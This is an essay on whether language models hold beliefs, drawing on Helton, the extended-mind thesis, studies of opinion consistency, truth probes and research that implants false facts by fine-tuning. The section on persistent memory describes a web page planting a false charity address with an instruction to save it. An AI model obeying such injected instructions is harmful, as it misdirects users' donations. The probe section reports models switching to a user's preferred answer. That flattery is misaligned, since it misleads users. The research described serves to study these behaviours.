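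1. If someone believes a proposition and has strong enough evidence against it, which nothing else undercuts, then rationality requires her to revise the belief, unless another obligation outweighs this one.
2. If rationality requires her to revise a mental state, then she is able to revise it with the psychological mechanisms and skills that she already has.
3. Therefore, if someone believes a proposition and has such evidence against it, she is able to revise the belief with the mechanisms and skills that she already has.

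Revising a belief, in this sense, means giving it up, suspending it or holding it less firmly. If a person could do none of these things in the face of good evidence, her state would be something other than a belief, such as a supposition or a pretence. Helton claims only that people can follow the evidence, not that they usually do, so she can accept that people are often quite stubborn and still have beliefs.

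One objection to the first premise is that people can't choose what they believe, and that nobody has a duty to do what she can't choose to do. Helton answers with examples of emotion. Someone who has hurt a friend ought to feel remorse. If she feels none, the friend may reasonably hold this against her, even though she can't feel remorse at will, and pretending would not put things right. People can also do many things that they can't do at will, such as falling asleep or recognising a relative's voice.

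The second premise depends on the words "already has". Someone who reads Mandarin may be obliged to change her mind when she sees a Chinese translation of a text she has misunderstood, but someone who doesn't read Mandarin isn't, even if she could take classes. Helton considers whether the two readers differ only in their evidence, and offers another case to show that ability matters too. A student working through a long proof has all the evidence she needs to reach a difficult conclusion, but she is already at the limit of what her mind can process. Helton thinks rationality doesn't require her to reach it.

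Being unable to respond to evidence counts against having a belief only if the inability comes from missing mechanisms or skills. Suppose a woman is so fond of a friend that she can't accept overwhelming evidence that the friend has stolen from her. Her affection is a state of mind, whether passing or lasting, rather than a lack of ability, and she would see the truth if she were no longer fond of the friend. She can therefore still believe that the friend is innocent, and she still ought to revise that belief.

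Helton's most difficult case is Sheryl, who learns from excellent evidence that her local farmers' market takes place on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to revise this one idea. When the market moves to Sundays, Sheryl sees the flyers, hears about the change from her friends, and even comes across the market on a Sunday, but she keeps telling people that it is on Fridays and turns up every Friday to shop. Helton accepts that, on her view, Sheryl doesn't believe that the market is on Fridays. She defends this partly by pointing out that other states can also guide action and reasoning. For example, a geometry student can draw conclusions from the supposition that some triangle has four sides without believing it.

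Many readers will find it easier to say that Sheryl has a belief that has gone wrong. An interpretationist would certainly want to, since crediting her with the belief predicts where she will be on Friday. Helton's reply to the objection that rules of rationality never guide people is also in some tension with her own account. She says that such a norm is "a measuring tape, not a whip", but a measuring tape can show that someone is too short for a job without implying that she could be taller. If norms of rationality only measure how well people think, perhaps Sheryl has a belief that falls short of them, even if she can't do better. Helton would point to the reader of Mandarin and the student with the proof, whose obligations do seem to depend on what they can do. Those cases support her premise, but they are weaker reasons for saying that Sheryl doesn't believe what she acts on every week.

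Frankish observes that models "do not update their inner architecture in the light of their interactions". He gives this, along with their lack of needs and of a social life, as a reason for denying that models want to inform or persuade anyone, but he doesn't count it against their having beliefs. A sceptic who wanted to use his observation to argue against belief would have to add Helton's condition and show that models fail it.

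### The office that moved

Suppose a charity has its head office at 40 Dock Street for many years, so that the address appears often in a chatbot's training text. The charity then moves to 9 Station Road. On Monday a user pastes the announcement into a conversation and asks for help planning a visit. The chatbot addresses her letter to Station Road, works out that she should take the train rather than the ferry, and warns her that the map in last year's leaflet is out of date. On Tuesday she opens a new conversation without the announcement and asks where the charity's office is, and the chatbot answers 40 Dock Street.

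On Monday the model seems to meet Helton's condition. It had good evidence in its context, and that evidence changed its answer about the address and several answers that depended on it. The model needed no new skill, since training had already given it the ability to use what is in its context. Helton adds that a real ability must work across a range of similar circumstances, because correctly guessing the meaning of a Chinese sentence doesn't mean that someone can read Mandarin. The case that a model is able to revise would be weaker if it accepted the pasted announcement but ignored the same news in the user's own words.

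The model's answer on Tuesday is wrong because it no longer has the announcement, not because it fails to respond to evidence. Helton allows that a person can believe that Missoula is the capital of Montana even if she never learns otherwise, provided she would change her mind if she did. Likewise, the model would change its answer to Station Road on Tuesday if the user pasted in the announcement again.

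A critic could reply that the model revised nothing on Monday. The weights that make "40 Dock Street" a likely answer were the same before and after the announcement, which only overrode them for an hour. If the belief is a state of the weights, the evidence didn't change it, just as the flyers didn't change Sheryl's idea. This is roughly why Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that, on Helton's argument, models could have occurrent beliefs without standing ones. But Sheryl's case is quite different, because she goes to the market on Friday despite having all the evidence, whereas the model stops giving the old address for as long as it has the announcement.

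H.M. is a closer match. He left the bungalow in 1974 to live with a relative, but when a researcher asked him three years later where he lived, he gave the bungalow's address. People had presumably told him about the move, and he could probably take it in for as long as he kept it in mind. Most of us would say that in 1977 he had a false belief about where he lived. If so, a correction's failure to last doesn't by itself show that there was no belief to correct. Helton doesn't say how long a revision must last. Anyone using her argument against models would have to add that a revision must be permanent, or nearly so, and would then have to deny that H.M. had any belief about his address.

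Developers could make the correction last by training the model on newer text that gives the new address, or by implanting that single fact through further training. But this wouldn't help the model meet Helton's condition, because she requires believers to do the revising themselves, using abilities they already have. In retraining, the developers choose the text and the date, and they alter the model's weights. This is more like a surgeon repairing Sheryl's lesion than Sheryl reading a flyer and changing her mind. Retraining shows that the stored address isn't permanent, but if models meet Helton's condition, they do so through what they do with evidence during a conversation.

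### Notes from one conversation to the next

Persistent memory is another way to make Monday's correction last, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all now offer it in some form. Depending on the design, the software may save a short note when the user asks, or when a model picks out a detail that seems likely to be useful. It may also keep old conversations and search them. When the user starts a new conversation or asks a relevant question, the software adds the notes or search results to the context the model processes. Agents can do much the same with files. A coding agent might note in a file at the end of a session that a certain test always fails on Windows, then read the file when it next starts work.

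If the software had saved a note of the charity's new office address, 9 Station Road, the chatbot would probably have given it on Tuesday. Frankish briefly considers one such system, Replika, a companion chatbot that collects information about each user and adapts its replies accordingly. He allows that this might justify crediting it with beliefs about individual users, but he sees no reason to think that it also gives the chatbot a desire to communicate with them.

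On Tuesday, with the note in its context, the model is in the same position as on Monday with the announcement. Monday night is a less clear case, since the note is in storage and no conversation is taking place. A person who read the announcement of the move on Monday would still believe it while she slept. Whether a chatbot with a saved note has a comparable belief overnight depends on whether a belief can be partly outside the system that does the thinking.

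Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that a person's beliefs can be stored partly outside the head. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes useful information in a notebook that he always carries. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in the notebook and sets off too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. Their general principle is that if something outside the head plays the same role as a mental process, its location shouldn't affect whether it counts as part of the mind.

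A written record must meet certain conditions to count as part of a person's beliefs. Gunn summarises the original ones as requiring that the outside resource be readily available, portable and relied upon. Parsell (2005), in *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment*, cites a further condition from Clark's later work, that the person should more or less automatically accept what the resource supplies. Clark and Chalmers also considered requiring that Otto had consciously accepted the information in the past, but left open whether belief needs this.

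A note that the software adds to every conversation is more readily available to the model than Otto's notebook is to him, because the model doesn't have to look it up. If the software has to search for notes, it may miss the right one. For example, when a user asks where to send a donation, the search might not find a note about an office move. People's memories fail in this way too, so occasional misses don't rule out belief.

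Otto's notebook is **portable** because he takes it everywhere. Saved notes usually belong to one user's account. If another user asks the same model for the charity's address on Tuesday, the first user's note won't be in the context, and the answer will again be Dock Street. The notes can at most support a belief held by the model together with one user's notes, and not by the model in general. (Which of these things could be a believer at all is a question in its own right.)

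Whether the system relies on its notes depends on the product and its settings. If a user turns the memory feature off, the model loses access to the notes. With the feature on, the software routinely supplies them, and the model's answers regularly depend on them.

**Automatic acceptance** is the most awkward condition, even for Otto. The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected that other people can tamper with a notebook, unlike a brain, because it is in a public place, so a sensible person should be wary of relying on it. Parsell finds this persuasive. The worry is more pressing for a chatbot, which is easy to deceive if it accepts its notes without question. Someone who wanted to redirect the charity's donations could put a false address on a web page with an instruction to save it, and an agent that read the page might store the address and use it for months. A chatbot that checks each note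 against other sources is safer, but it is treating the notes as testimony and not as its own memory.

Saved notes meet the condition about past acceptance only in some cases. In the office example, the note exists because the model used the announcement on Monday, so it records something the model had already accepted. But some products also let users write or edit notes. If the user had typed the new address into the list, the model would not have encountered it before Tuesday.

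### Objections to Otto

The oldest objection to the Otto case is that before he opens the notebook, he believes only that the address is in it, and he comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street when he reads the entry. Clark and Chalmers thought this needlessly complicated, since nobody explains Inga's trip by saying that she believed the address was in her memory and then looked it up there. The objection applies differently to a chatbot. Otto knows that he has a notebook and decides to consult it, whereas a chatbot whose software adds notes automatically doesn't decide to consult them, so its use of notes is more like Inga's effortless recall. But before the software adds the note, nothing is happening in the model, so there isn't even a belief about where to look.

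Other critics worry about how far the mind would extend. If Otto believes what is in his notebook, then anyone with a smartphone may seem to believe everything on the internet. The conditions are meant to rule this out, since people don't automatically accept what they find online and rely on very little of it. For the same reason, a chatbot doesn't believe the web's contents just because it can search them. A few dozen notes that it uses in every conversation are a better candidate for beliefs.

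New information also spreads differently in memory than in a notebook. When Inga learns that the museum has moved, she will probably drop her plan to have lunch at the café next door to the old building. Otto may correct the address on one page and leave the lunch plan on another. A chatbot could similarly have a new note about Station Road and an old one saying the user takes the ferry to the charity's office. If both are in the context, the model can detect the conflict. If the software supplies only the old note, the model may send her to the ferry. A system that often made such mistakes would fall short of Schwitzgebel's condition that a believer draws the obvious conclusions from what it believes, even if each note met every condition set for Otto's notebook.

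*Agents and Philosophy*, an online survey of philosophical questions about AI agents, applies the extended mind thesis to agents with persistent memory. It treats the model, its tools and its stored information as one cognitive system, and compares testing the model alone to testing Otto with his notebook hidden. Testing the whole system is a good way to learn how an agent will behave, but it doesn't settle where the agent's beliefs are. An opponent of Clark and Chalmers could test Otto with his notebook and still hold that he forms the belief only when he reads it. Gertler, a critic of Clark and Chalmers's argument, calls its claim about particular beliefs more contentious than its claim that a calculator can be part of how someone thinks.

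Even if the entry in Otto's notebook is not itself a belief, he can still believe that the museum is on 53rd Street as he walks there after reading it. Similarly, a model could read its notes and form a belief anew in each conversation. The system would then have something that works much like a lasting belief, even though no belief persists between conversations. Notes also help with Helton's demand, because a system that can replace an outdated note as part of its normal operation can make a correction last without changing its weights.

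### Which beliefs does forgetting threaten?

Without saved notes, a model can't carry forward anything it learned only from a conversation, such as the user's name, the charity's new address, or what the model itself said the day before. If it believed these things, it believed them only while they were in the context. Forgetting them later doesn't mean it didn't believe them then, and it doesn't affect any beliefs the model got from training, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

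A model's view about rent control may or may not outlast a conversation. If training has given the model a settled leaning towards the policy, it will have that leaning in every conversation, but if it favours the policy only after working through one user's arguments, that conclusion is lost when the conversation ends. In the invented case, a note recording Monday's answer would probably have made Tuesday's answer agree with it. But the model would have been copying the result of a random draw, so the agreement would be no evidence that it had a view on Monday.

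## Do models give the same opinion when asked again?

The model in the rent-control case changes sides from one conversation to the next. Without saved notes, each new conversation is a separate trial, so researchers can measure how often real models do this. They repeat a question many times, or vary its wording, the order of the options, the language or the form of the answer, and count how many times the model's answer changes.

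If the wording of a question stays the same, only random sampling can make a model's answers differ. Rewording the question can also change the probability of each answer, so a model might always answer yes to one wording and no to another.

### Questions with and without an answer key

Rewording affects answers even to questions of fact. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on reworded questions from standard exams for AI systems. On average, a model gave the same answer to every version of about 70 to 85 per cent of the questions, and two to four different answers to the rest. When the answers to such a question differ, at least one must be wrong, and the answer key shows which, but there is no answer key for matters of opinion such as rent control.

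Chat models also vary more on disputed topics than on settled ones. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) compared controversial topics, such as euthanasia, with uncontroversial ones, such as national parks. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, was more than twice as consistent across related questions on uncontroversial topics. For GPT-4o the difference was only about 17 per cent. Some questions about values still get stable answers. Llama 3 hardly varied on women's rights, though it varied almost as much as the measure allowed on euthanasia.

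### Two verdicts from 2024

Another study from the same year, of models that have since been replaced, reached a much less favourable conclusion. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Many of the models would not choose. In a sample of 100 replies that didn't fit the format, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, typically with a phrase like "As an AI". The researchers then added pressure to the prompts. The most extreme version told the model that unless it chose, the user would lose their job and a grandmother would die.

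They then took the two most compliant models, turned off random sampling, and asked for an opinion in ten slightly different ways. Mistral 7B gave contradictory answers on 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Each model also mostly agreed with about a third of the propositions when picking from a list, but mostly disagreed with them when writing freely. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models are clearly much less stable than people, but they did not ask any people the same questions.

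Moore and colleagues compared models with people and found large models at least as consistent as their 165 human participants. On a scale where 0.46 is a complete reversal, the average inconsistency across related questions was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for Llama 3. But the method favors the models, because it compared the answers people gave with each other, while for models it compared the probabilities of the possible answers. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.7 under every wording would count as perfectly consistent, even though two answers drawn from those probabilities would often conflict. A person who leaned towards "yes" just as strongly would have to pick an answer each time, and would look inconsistent.

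### Current models

When a question is repeated in the same words, most current models rarely change sides. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten disputed topics, including abortion, gun control and Brexit, and ran each prompt five times. They counted a contradiction whenever the five answers to a prompt fell on both sides of neutral. With multiple-choice answers, Claude Haiku 5.5 had no contradictions, and GPT-6 Luna had them on about 4 per cent of prompts. In free text, neither model exceeded 2.2 per cent. The least steady model, Qwen 3.6 27B, reached 17.4 per cent.

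A model that split 70 to 30 on every prompt would have done far worse. The chance that five of its answers all agree is

0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.17

so about 83 per cent of prompts would have produced a contradiction. Even a 95 to 5 split would have produced one on 23 per cent of them. Splits as even as the one in the rent-control case must therefore be uncommon. The test was lenient in two respects, however. A move from support to neutrality did not count as a contradiction, and the prompts used slanted language that may have pushed all five answers the same way.

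For some models, the slant of the question mattered more than chance. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Swapping the terms moved the answer to the other side in 16.9 per cent of pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2 per cent for the three closed ones. GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9 per cent of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9 per cent. The paired terms aren't exact synonyms, so a careful person might also react to the difference. But when a prompt described the user as liberal or conservative, every model with enough usable answers also moved towards that user's side.

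The form of the answer can make a steady judgement look unsteady. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 1.35 million separate requests. Some requests asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and others whether it opposed it. Let *a* be the probability of an answer that endorses the action when the question is "Do you approve?", and *o* the same probability when the question is "Do you oppose?", where endorsing it means saying no. Huang then separates two quantities:

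stance = *a* + *o* − 1

pull of the question's form = *a* − *o*

A model that says no to everything has *a* = 0 and *o* = 1. Its stance is 0 and its pull is −1, so its answers don't show whether it favors the action. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, came close to this, with an average pull of −0.91 when "yes" was listed before "no".

Huang also asked the models to rate how acceptable each course of action was, using different scales and wordings. These ratings were much steadier, with a typical spread between equivalent ways of asking of 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, depending on the model and its settings. The decisions the models stated in free text agreed closely with the ratings. No request had access to any other, so the agreement can't have come from remembering earlier answers. Huang attributes it to a stable underlying disposition. This is good evidence that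 a model can be consistent across conversations without remembering them.

Some earlier findings of instability may also be partly due to how the questions were asked. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, cites research in which models' answers to political surveys could look statistically random once researchers corrected for the order of the options. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which compared several ways of measuring a model's political stance, warns that disagreement between methods doesn't necessarily mean the stance is unstable.

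A model's stance can also change with the language of the question, which is harder to dismiss as a quirk of format. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, on 24 political issues. On disputes between countries with different languages, the models' stances reversed between the two languages in 36.7 per cent of cases. GPT-4o-mini favoured Greece in the Aegean Islands dispute when asked in Greek, and Turkey when asked in Turkish. The researchers suggest that a prompt in one language makes the model draw more on what people have written in that language. Yet in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the model kept the same stance under every method, including reversed questions and counterarguments.

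Larger models do not seem to be reliably more consistent in their opinions. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models' political answers mostly varied less between languages. But *Whose Side Are You On?* found that consistency across prompts rose with size in only one of four model families, though it tested only models small enough to run locally.

### Seven answers out of ten

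Suppose someone asks a model in ten new conversations whether rent control is just, and it says yes in seven. If its long-run rate of saying yes is 70 per cent, two random answers will agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 50 per cent for two flips of a fair coin. Ten conversations are too few to establish that rate, since a fair coin lands heads at least seven times in ten about 17 per cent of the time. If several hundred more conversations confirmed the rate, it could mean at least three things.

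The model might have a credence of 0.7 that rent control is just, which the random draw turns into a yes or a no. People don't usually report a credence this way. Someone who is 70 per cent confident of rain says "probably" every time, rather than "yes" seven times and "no" three times. Still, answer probabilities behave somewhat like confidence. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) altered the prompts given to models that judge which of two responses is better, to see when their verdicts flipped. Each additional 0.1 in a model's margin roughly halved the odds of a flip.

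Or the model might have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they gave later. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes these "non-attitudes" as answers from people who have no real opinion but want to be helpful or to avoid seeming ignorant. Such answers don't predict behaviour or fit with related attitudes, and survey results change sharply when "I don't know" is an option. A chatbot trained to be helpful might well give the same sort of answer.

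*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) offers a more generous reading of unstable answers. According to a summary on adambrown.info, the theory has three axioms. Most people have considerations on both sides of most issues. They answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment. Chance partly determines which ones are salient, though people are more likely to think of those they have thought about recently. A person can therefore give different answers at different times while holding the same set of considerations.

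A small example shows how this could produce seven yeses in ten. Suppose a model has five equally weighty reasons to draw on about rent control, three for and two against. In each conversation three of the five come up at random, and its answer follows the majority. Of the ten possible sets of three, one contains all three reasons for, six contain two for and one against, and three contain one for and two against. Seven of the ten sets therefore lead to a yes.

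If the question mentions a reason against the policy, so that this reason always comes up, the share of yes answers falls to 50 per cent. If it mentions a reason in favour, the share rises to 83 per cent. If it supplies all five reasons, the model always says yes. A credence should not change in this way, because someone who has already taken all five reasons into account should be no more or less confident after hearing one of them again.

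The table shows what each reading would lead one to expect from further tests, each repeated in several hundred fresh conversations.

| Test | Credence of 0.7 | No opinion | Answer depends on considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for confidence from 0 to 100 that the policy is just | Close to 70 each time | Scattered, or dependent on the scale | Higher or lower with the reasons that come up |
| Ask whether the policy is *unjust* | Yes about 30% of the time | Possibly yes about 70% of the time again | Yes about 30% of the time |
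| Offer "no settled view" as an option | Sometimes chosen, with a lean towards "just" | Chosen very often | Chosen mainly when the reasons are balanced |
| Supply all the familiar reasons | Still about 70% yes | No dependable change | Nearly always yes |
| Ask about related policies, such as limits on eviction | Answers fit together | Answers unrelated | Answers vary with shared reasons |

No study has run all these tests on a single question, but existing results bear on some of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives steady ratings of the same dilemmas on which it tends to say no to both "approve" and "oppose", so those answers alone don't establish a non-attitude. Reversing the question can also miss a bias. GPT-5.6-Luna, with no extended reasoning, passed that check, but when Huang used neutral labels such as A and B, it favoured whichever label stood for the affirmative verdict. *On the Alignment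 of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that every model it tested was fully consistent across related questions about gender equality. Only GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent about atheism and democracy, though each topic had only two to four questions.

The considerations reading fits one of Alali and colleagues' examples especially well. When asked whether demands for democracy had triggered the Arab Spring, GPT-5 answered yes, adding that unemployment and corruption had intensified the anger. After a brief counterargument, it answered no, giving unemployment and corruption as the main causes and democracy as the means of addressing them. Both replies used much the same considerations but gave them different weight. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also found that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were highly decisive about moral scenarios in their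 basic form, yet often reversed their judgements when the scenarios gained emotional details or new consequences.

Other results fit less well. In Alali and colleagues' study, a brief argument for the opposing side changed 45 of the 216 stances. Brief arguments for both sides changed nearly as many, 37, although a balanced pair of familiar reasons should have had less effect. The shift towards a user's politics also fits poorly, because being told that the user is conservative gives the model no new reason for or against a policy. Some of the variation probably comes from the model adapting to the user, as when it gives way to pushback within a conversation.

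### Would people pass the same test?

A speaker in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* defends research on models' beliefs by pointing out that the beliefs people report also depend on how researchers ask. The argument is roughly that if people can hold firm opinions even though their answers change, it would be unfair to deny that models have opinions because their answers change too.

The research on surveys supports only part of this defence. Converse took many unstable answers as a sign that the respondents had no opinion on the issue. Zaller and Feldman credit the same people with real considerations, but not with a single settled answer for the survey to uncover. By either standard, a person or a model that supported rent control in seven interviews out of ten and opposed it in the other three would not clearly have an opinion in favour of it. But neither standard would rule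 out opinions on other subjects. Zaller later acknowledged that the account of public opinion in his 1992 book had overlooked some attitudes that are harder to shape. Similarly, a model's inconsistent answers about euthanasia are no reason to discount its consistent answers on women's rights.

The parallel with people fails in three ways. First, a person's answers are linked over time. If she thinks about her landlord on Monday, he is more likely to come to mind on Tuesday, and the theory of considerations relies on this. A model without saved notes is no more likely to bring something up on Tuesday because it came up on Monday.

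Someone who gives a new answer two years later may have learned something or changed her mind, but neither can explain why a model with the same weights gives a different answer to exactly the same text. This makes the model's variation easier to interpret, but it also means the variation can't be excused as a change of mind, as a person's might be.

Finally, a person gives one answer at a time, whereas a model can support rent control in thousands of conversations while opposing it in thousands of others. On Zaller and Feldman's account, we can still describe a person whose answers vary as a single, ambivalent thinker. It is much less clear whether a model's many conversations have a single thinker behind them.

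### Steady answers by design

Developers can train a model to say in every conversation that rent control is just, or to decline every time. A prompt can also make answers more uniform. In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) required models to sort information into facts, assumptions and emotional signals before making a decision. This made repeated answers more alike in 17 of 19 comparisons using older models and in all 12 using newer ones. The researchers stress that these results do not show that the decisions were any better.

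A trained answer may still express the model's own view, even if the developer chose it. People get many of their views from parents and teachers, and we usually still count those views as theirs. It matters more how much of the model's other behavior the training changed. A model has only learned to recite a line if it always says rent control is just when asked directly, but recommends abolishing it whenever a mayor asks for help with housing policy. If the training also changed its policy advice, its answers about eviction and its response to new evidence on rents, then on a dispositional account it would have much of what it takes to believe that rent control is just.

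Getting the same answer twice is weak evidence that a model has a stable opinion, as DeepSeek's answers about Xinjiang show. Alali and colleagues asked it whether China was violating human rights there, once directly and once after a brief counterargument. Both replies defended the government in nearly the same words and dismissed the allegations as politically driven. But in the full results, two of the four alternative ways of asking changed DeepSeek's stance on the issue.

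A trained refusal is a different case. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating on only 48 per cent of Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' standard survey questions. Most of its other replies described the debate without choosing a side. Röttger and colleagues argue that researchers who have to force a model to take a side can't justifiably draw conclusions about it from the side it takes. Their warning about forced answers is sensible, but a refusal doesn't show that the model has no opinion. A judge who refuses to discuss a pending case may have a firm opinion about it or none at all. A model that always declines to comment on rent control may still lean one way when it drafts a housing policy, and that would be some evidence of a belief.

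## Is there a stored belief behind the varying answers?

If a user asks in ten new conversations whether rent control is just, the model's internal activity is essentially identical in all ten until a random draw picks "yes" or "no". If the model has anything like a belief about rent control at that point, it has the same one in all ten conversations. Researchers can record this activity and try to interpret it.

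### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier, separate from the language model, that learns to detect some property from the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each list has 8,192 numbers. To build a probe for truth, researchers go through four steps:

1. They collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain".
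2. They give each statement to the model and record the activations at one layer, often for the last token, because only by then has the model processed the whole sentence.
3. They adjust the probe's own weights until its outputs match the labels "true" and "false".
4. They test the probe on statements that it did not see in training.

The probe never receives the sentence, only the numbers. Suppose that there were just two of them, *a* and *b*, and that training had produced this rule:

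score = 2*a* − *b* − 0.5

probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

If "Paris is in France" gives *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5, the score is 2 and the probability is 0.88. If "Paris is in Spain" gives *a* = −0.2 and *b* = 1.1, the score is −2 and the probability is 0.12. If the activations are points on a map, the probe is an arrow across it, with true statements lying further along the arrow. Researchers call such an arrow a truth direction. The 0.88 is the probe's probability that the first statement is true, and nothing in the training ties it to the model's credence.

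If the probe does well in the final step, the activations contain enough information to separate the true statements from the false ones. But the probe may be detecting something that merely coincides with truth in the examples. The model may also not use this information, just as someone could tell the time from the shadow of a factory chimney even though nothing in the factory depends on the shadow.

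### Probes that failed on "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) gave an early warning that probes can detect the wrong thing. They tested two methods on LLaMA 30B, a model Meta released in 2023. One came from Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained probes on about 6,000 labelled statements on subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. Those probes had done well even on subjects left out of their training.

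Levinstein and Herrmann got similarly good results until they tested negated statements. A probe that classifies "The earth orbits the sun" as true ought to classify "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as false. On negated statements, five of the six probes they first tried did worse than chance. On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the training data included other negated sentences.

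The second method, from Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It takes a sentence and its negation and trains a probe to give them probabilities, *p* and *q*, that keep this penalty low:

penalty = (1 − *p* − *q*)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)²

The first part is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a sentence and its negation. The second part keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for every sentence. On LLaMA 30B the probes achieved a low penalty, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent, where 50 is the lowest possible score. This can happen because a probe that gives every positive sentence 1 and every negated sentence 0 has a penalty of zero, even though it only detects the word "not".

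The penalty also pushes probes towards extreme probabilities. Assigning 0.6 and 0.4 incurs a penalty of 0.16, while assigning 0.99 and 0.01 incurs only 0.0001, however unsure the model is. Even a successful probe of this kind could not show whether a model has a credence of 0.7 that rent control is just.

These tests used particular probes on one older model, and later methods handle negation better. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes work by Bürger and colleagues, who found two truth directions, one that separates true from false in general and one that depends on whether the sentence is positive or negated. A probe trained only on positive sentences can't distinguish the two, and if it relies on the second, it can easily do worse than chance on sentences containing "not".

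### A signal the model may not use

Researchers test whether a model uses a signal by changing the signal and checking how the output changes. This is fairly simple for grammar. After the word "People", a model should predict "are", and if researchers change its representation from plural to singular, it should predict "is". Herrmann and Levinstein point out that truth is harder to test, because what a system does with a belief depends on its other goals. For example, true beliefs help both an honest adviser and a skilled liar, who say very different things.

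Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues ran a test of this kind, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). They trained probes on truths of definition, empirical facts, logical truths, facts within fiction (such as that Frodo carried the ring) and widely shared moral judgements. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others.

Probes trained on the ordinary truths worked badly on flattery. The researchers asked the model science questions, then asked again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They paired cases in which the model switched to the user's answer with cases in which it kept its original answer. The probes scored about 0.55 at telling these apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on all the material together did well on everything, including flattery. So the activations do contain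 a general truth signal, even though a probe trained on one subject can miss it.

Ying and colleagues then altered the model's activity along the directions they had found. Pushing along a direction specific to one subject made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while pushing along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. The model may therefore not use the general direction, even though it looked most like a single mark of truth.

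*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports the same difficulty in models trained to revise their estimates as an ideal reasoner would. When a probe could read a model's upcoming choice more accurately, the model also tended to behave more like the ideal reasoner. There was no such link for how accurately a probe could read the model's belief. The researchers concluded only that their probes could not establish whether the belief helped cause the predictions.

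### Planting a false fact

Researchers can try to create a belief in a model and examine how deep it goes, instead of looking for one that is already there. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, including one that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three ways of implanting a claim in Llama 3.3 70B: putting it in a persuasive prompt, making small targeted edits to the weights, and training the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that presented the claim as true. They mixed these documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

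Their tests covered three aspects of what they call belief depth:

- **Generality.** The model had to write software for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these tasks asks for the baking temperature, but the right temperature affects all of them.
- **Robustness.** The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.
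- **Internal representation.** Probes compared the model's activations for the false claim with its activations for things it had learned in the ordinary way.

The table shows the general pattern for conceivable claims. Results were worse for absurd ones, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

| Method | Claim guides related tasks | Claim survives challenge | Ordinary truth probe | Probe trained to catch implanted claims |
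|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes | Often not | Marks it true | Catches it |
| Targeted edits | Rarely | No | Less convincing | Catches it |
| Further training | Yes | Usually | Marks it true | Misses only the most plausible claims |

Longer reasoning did little to weaken the claims learned in further training. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of them in Qwen3 32B, which can reason at length before answering, and let it use up to 1,200 tokens. In one reasoning trace, the model described 350°F as common advice, compared it with the implanted 450°F, and answered 450°F.

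A model trained on an absurd claim could seem to believe it in one setting and not in another. After training on a false law of gravity, one model used the law to solve physics problems, but it correctly identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law.

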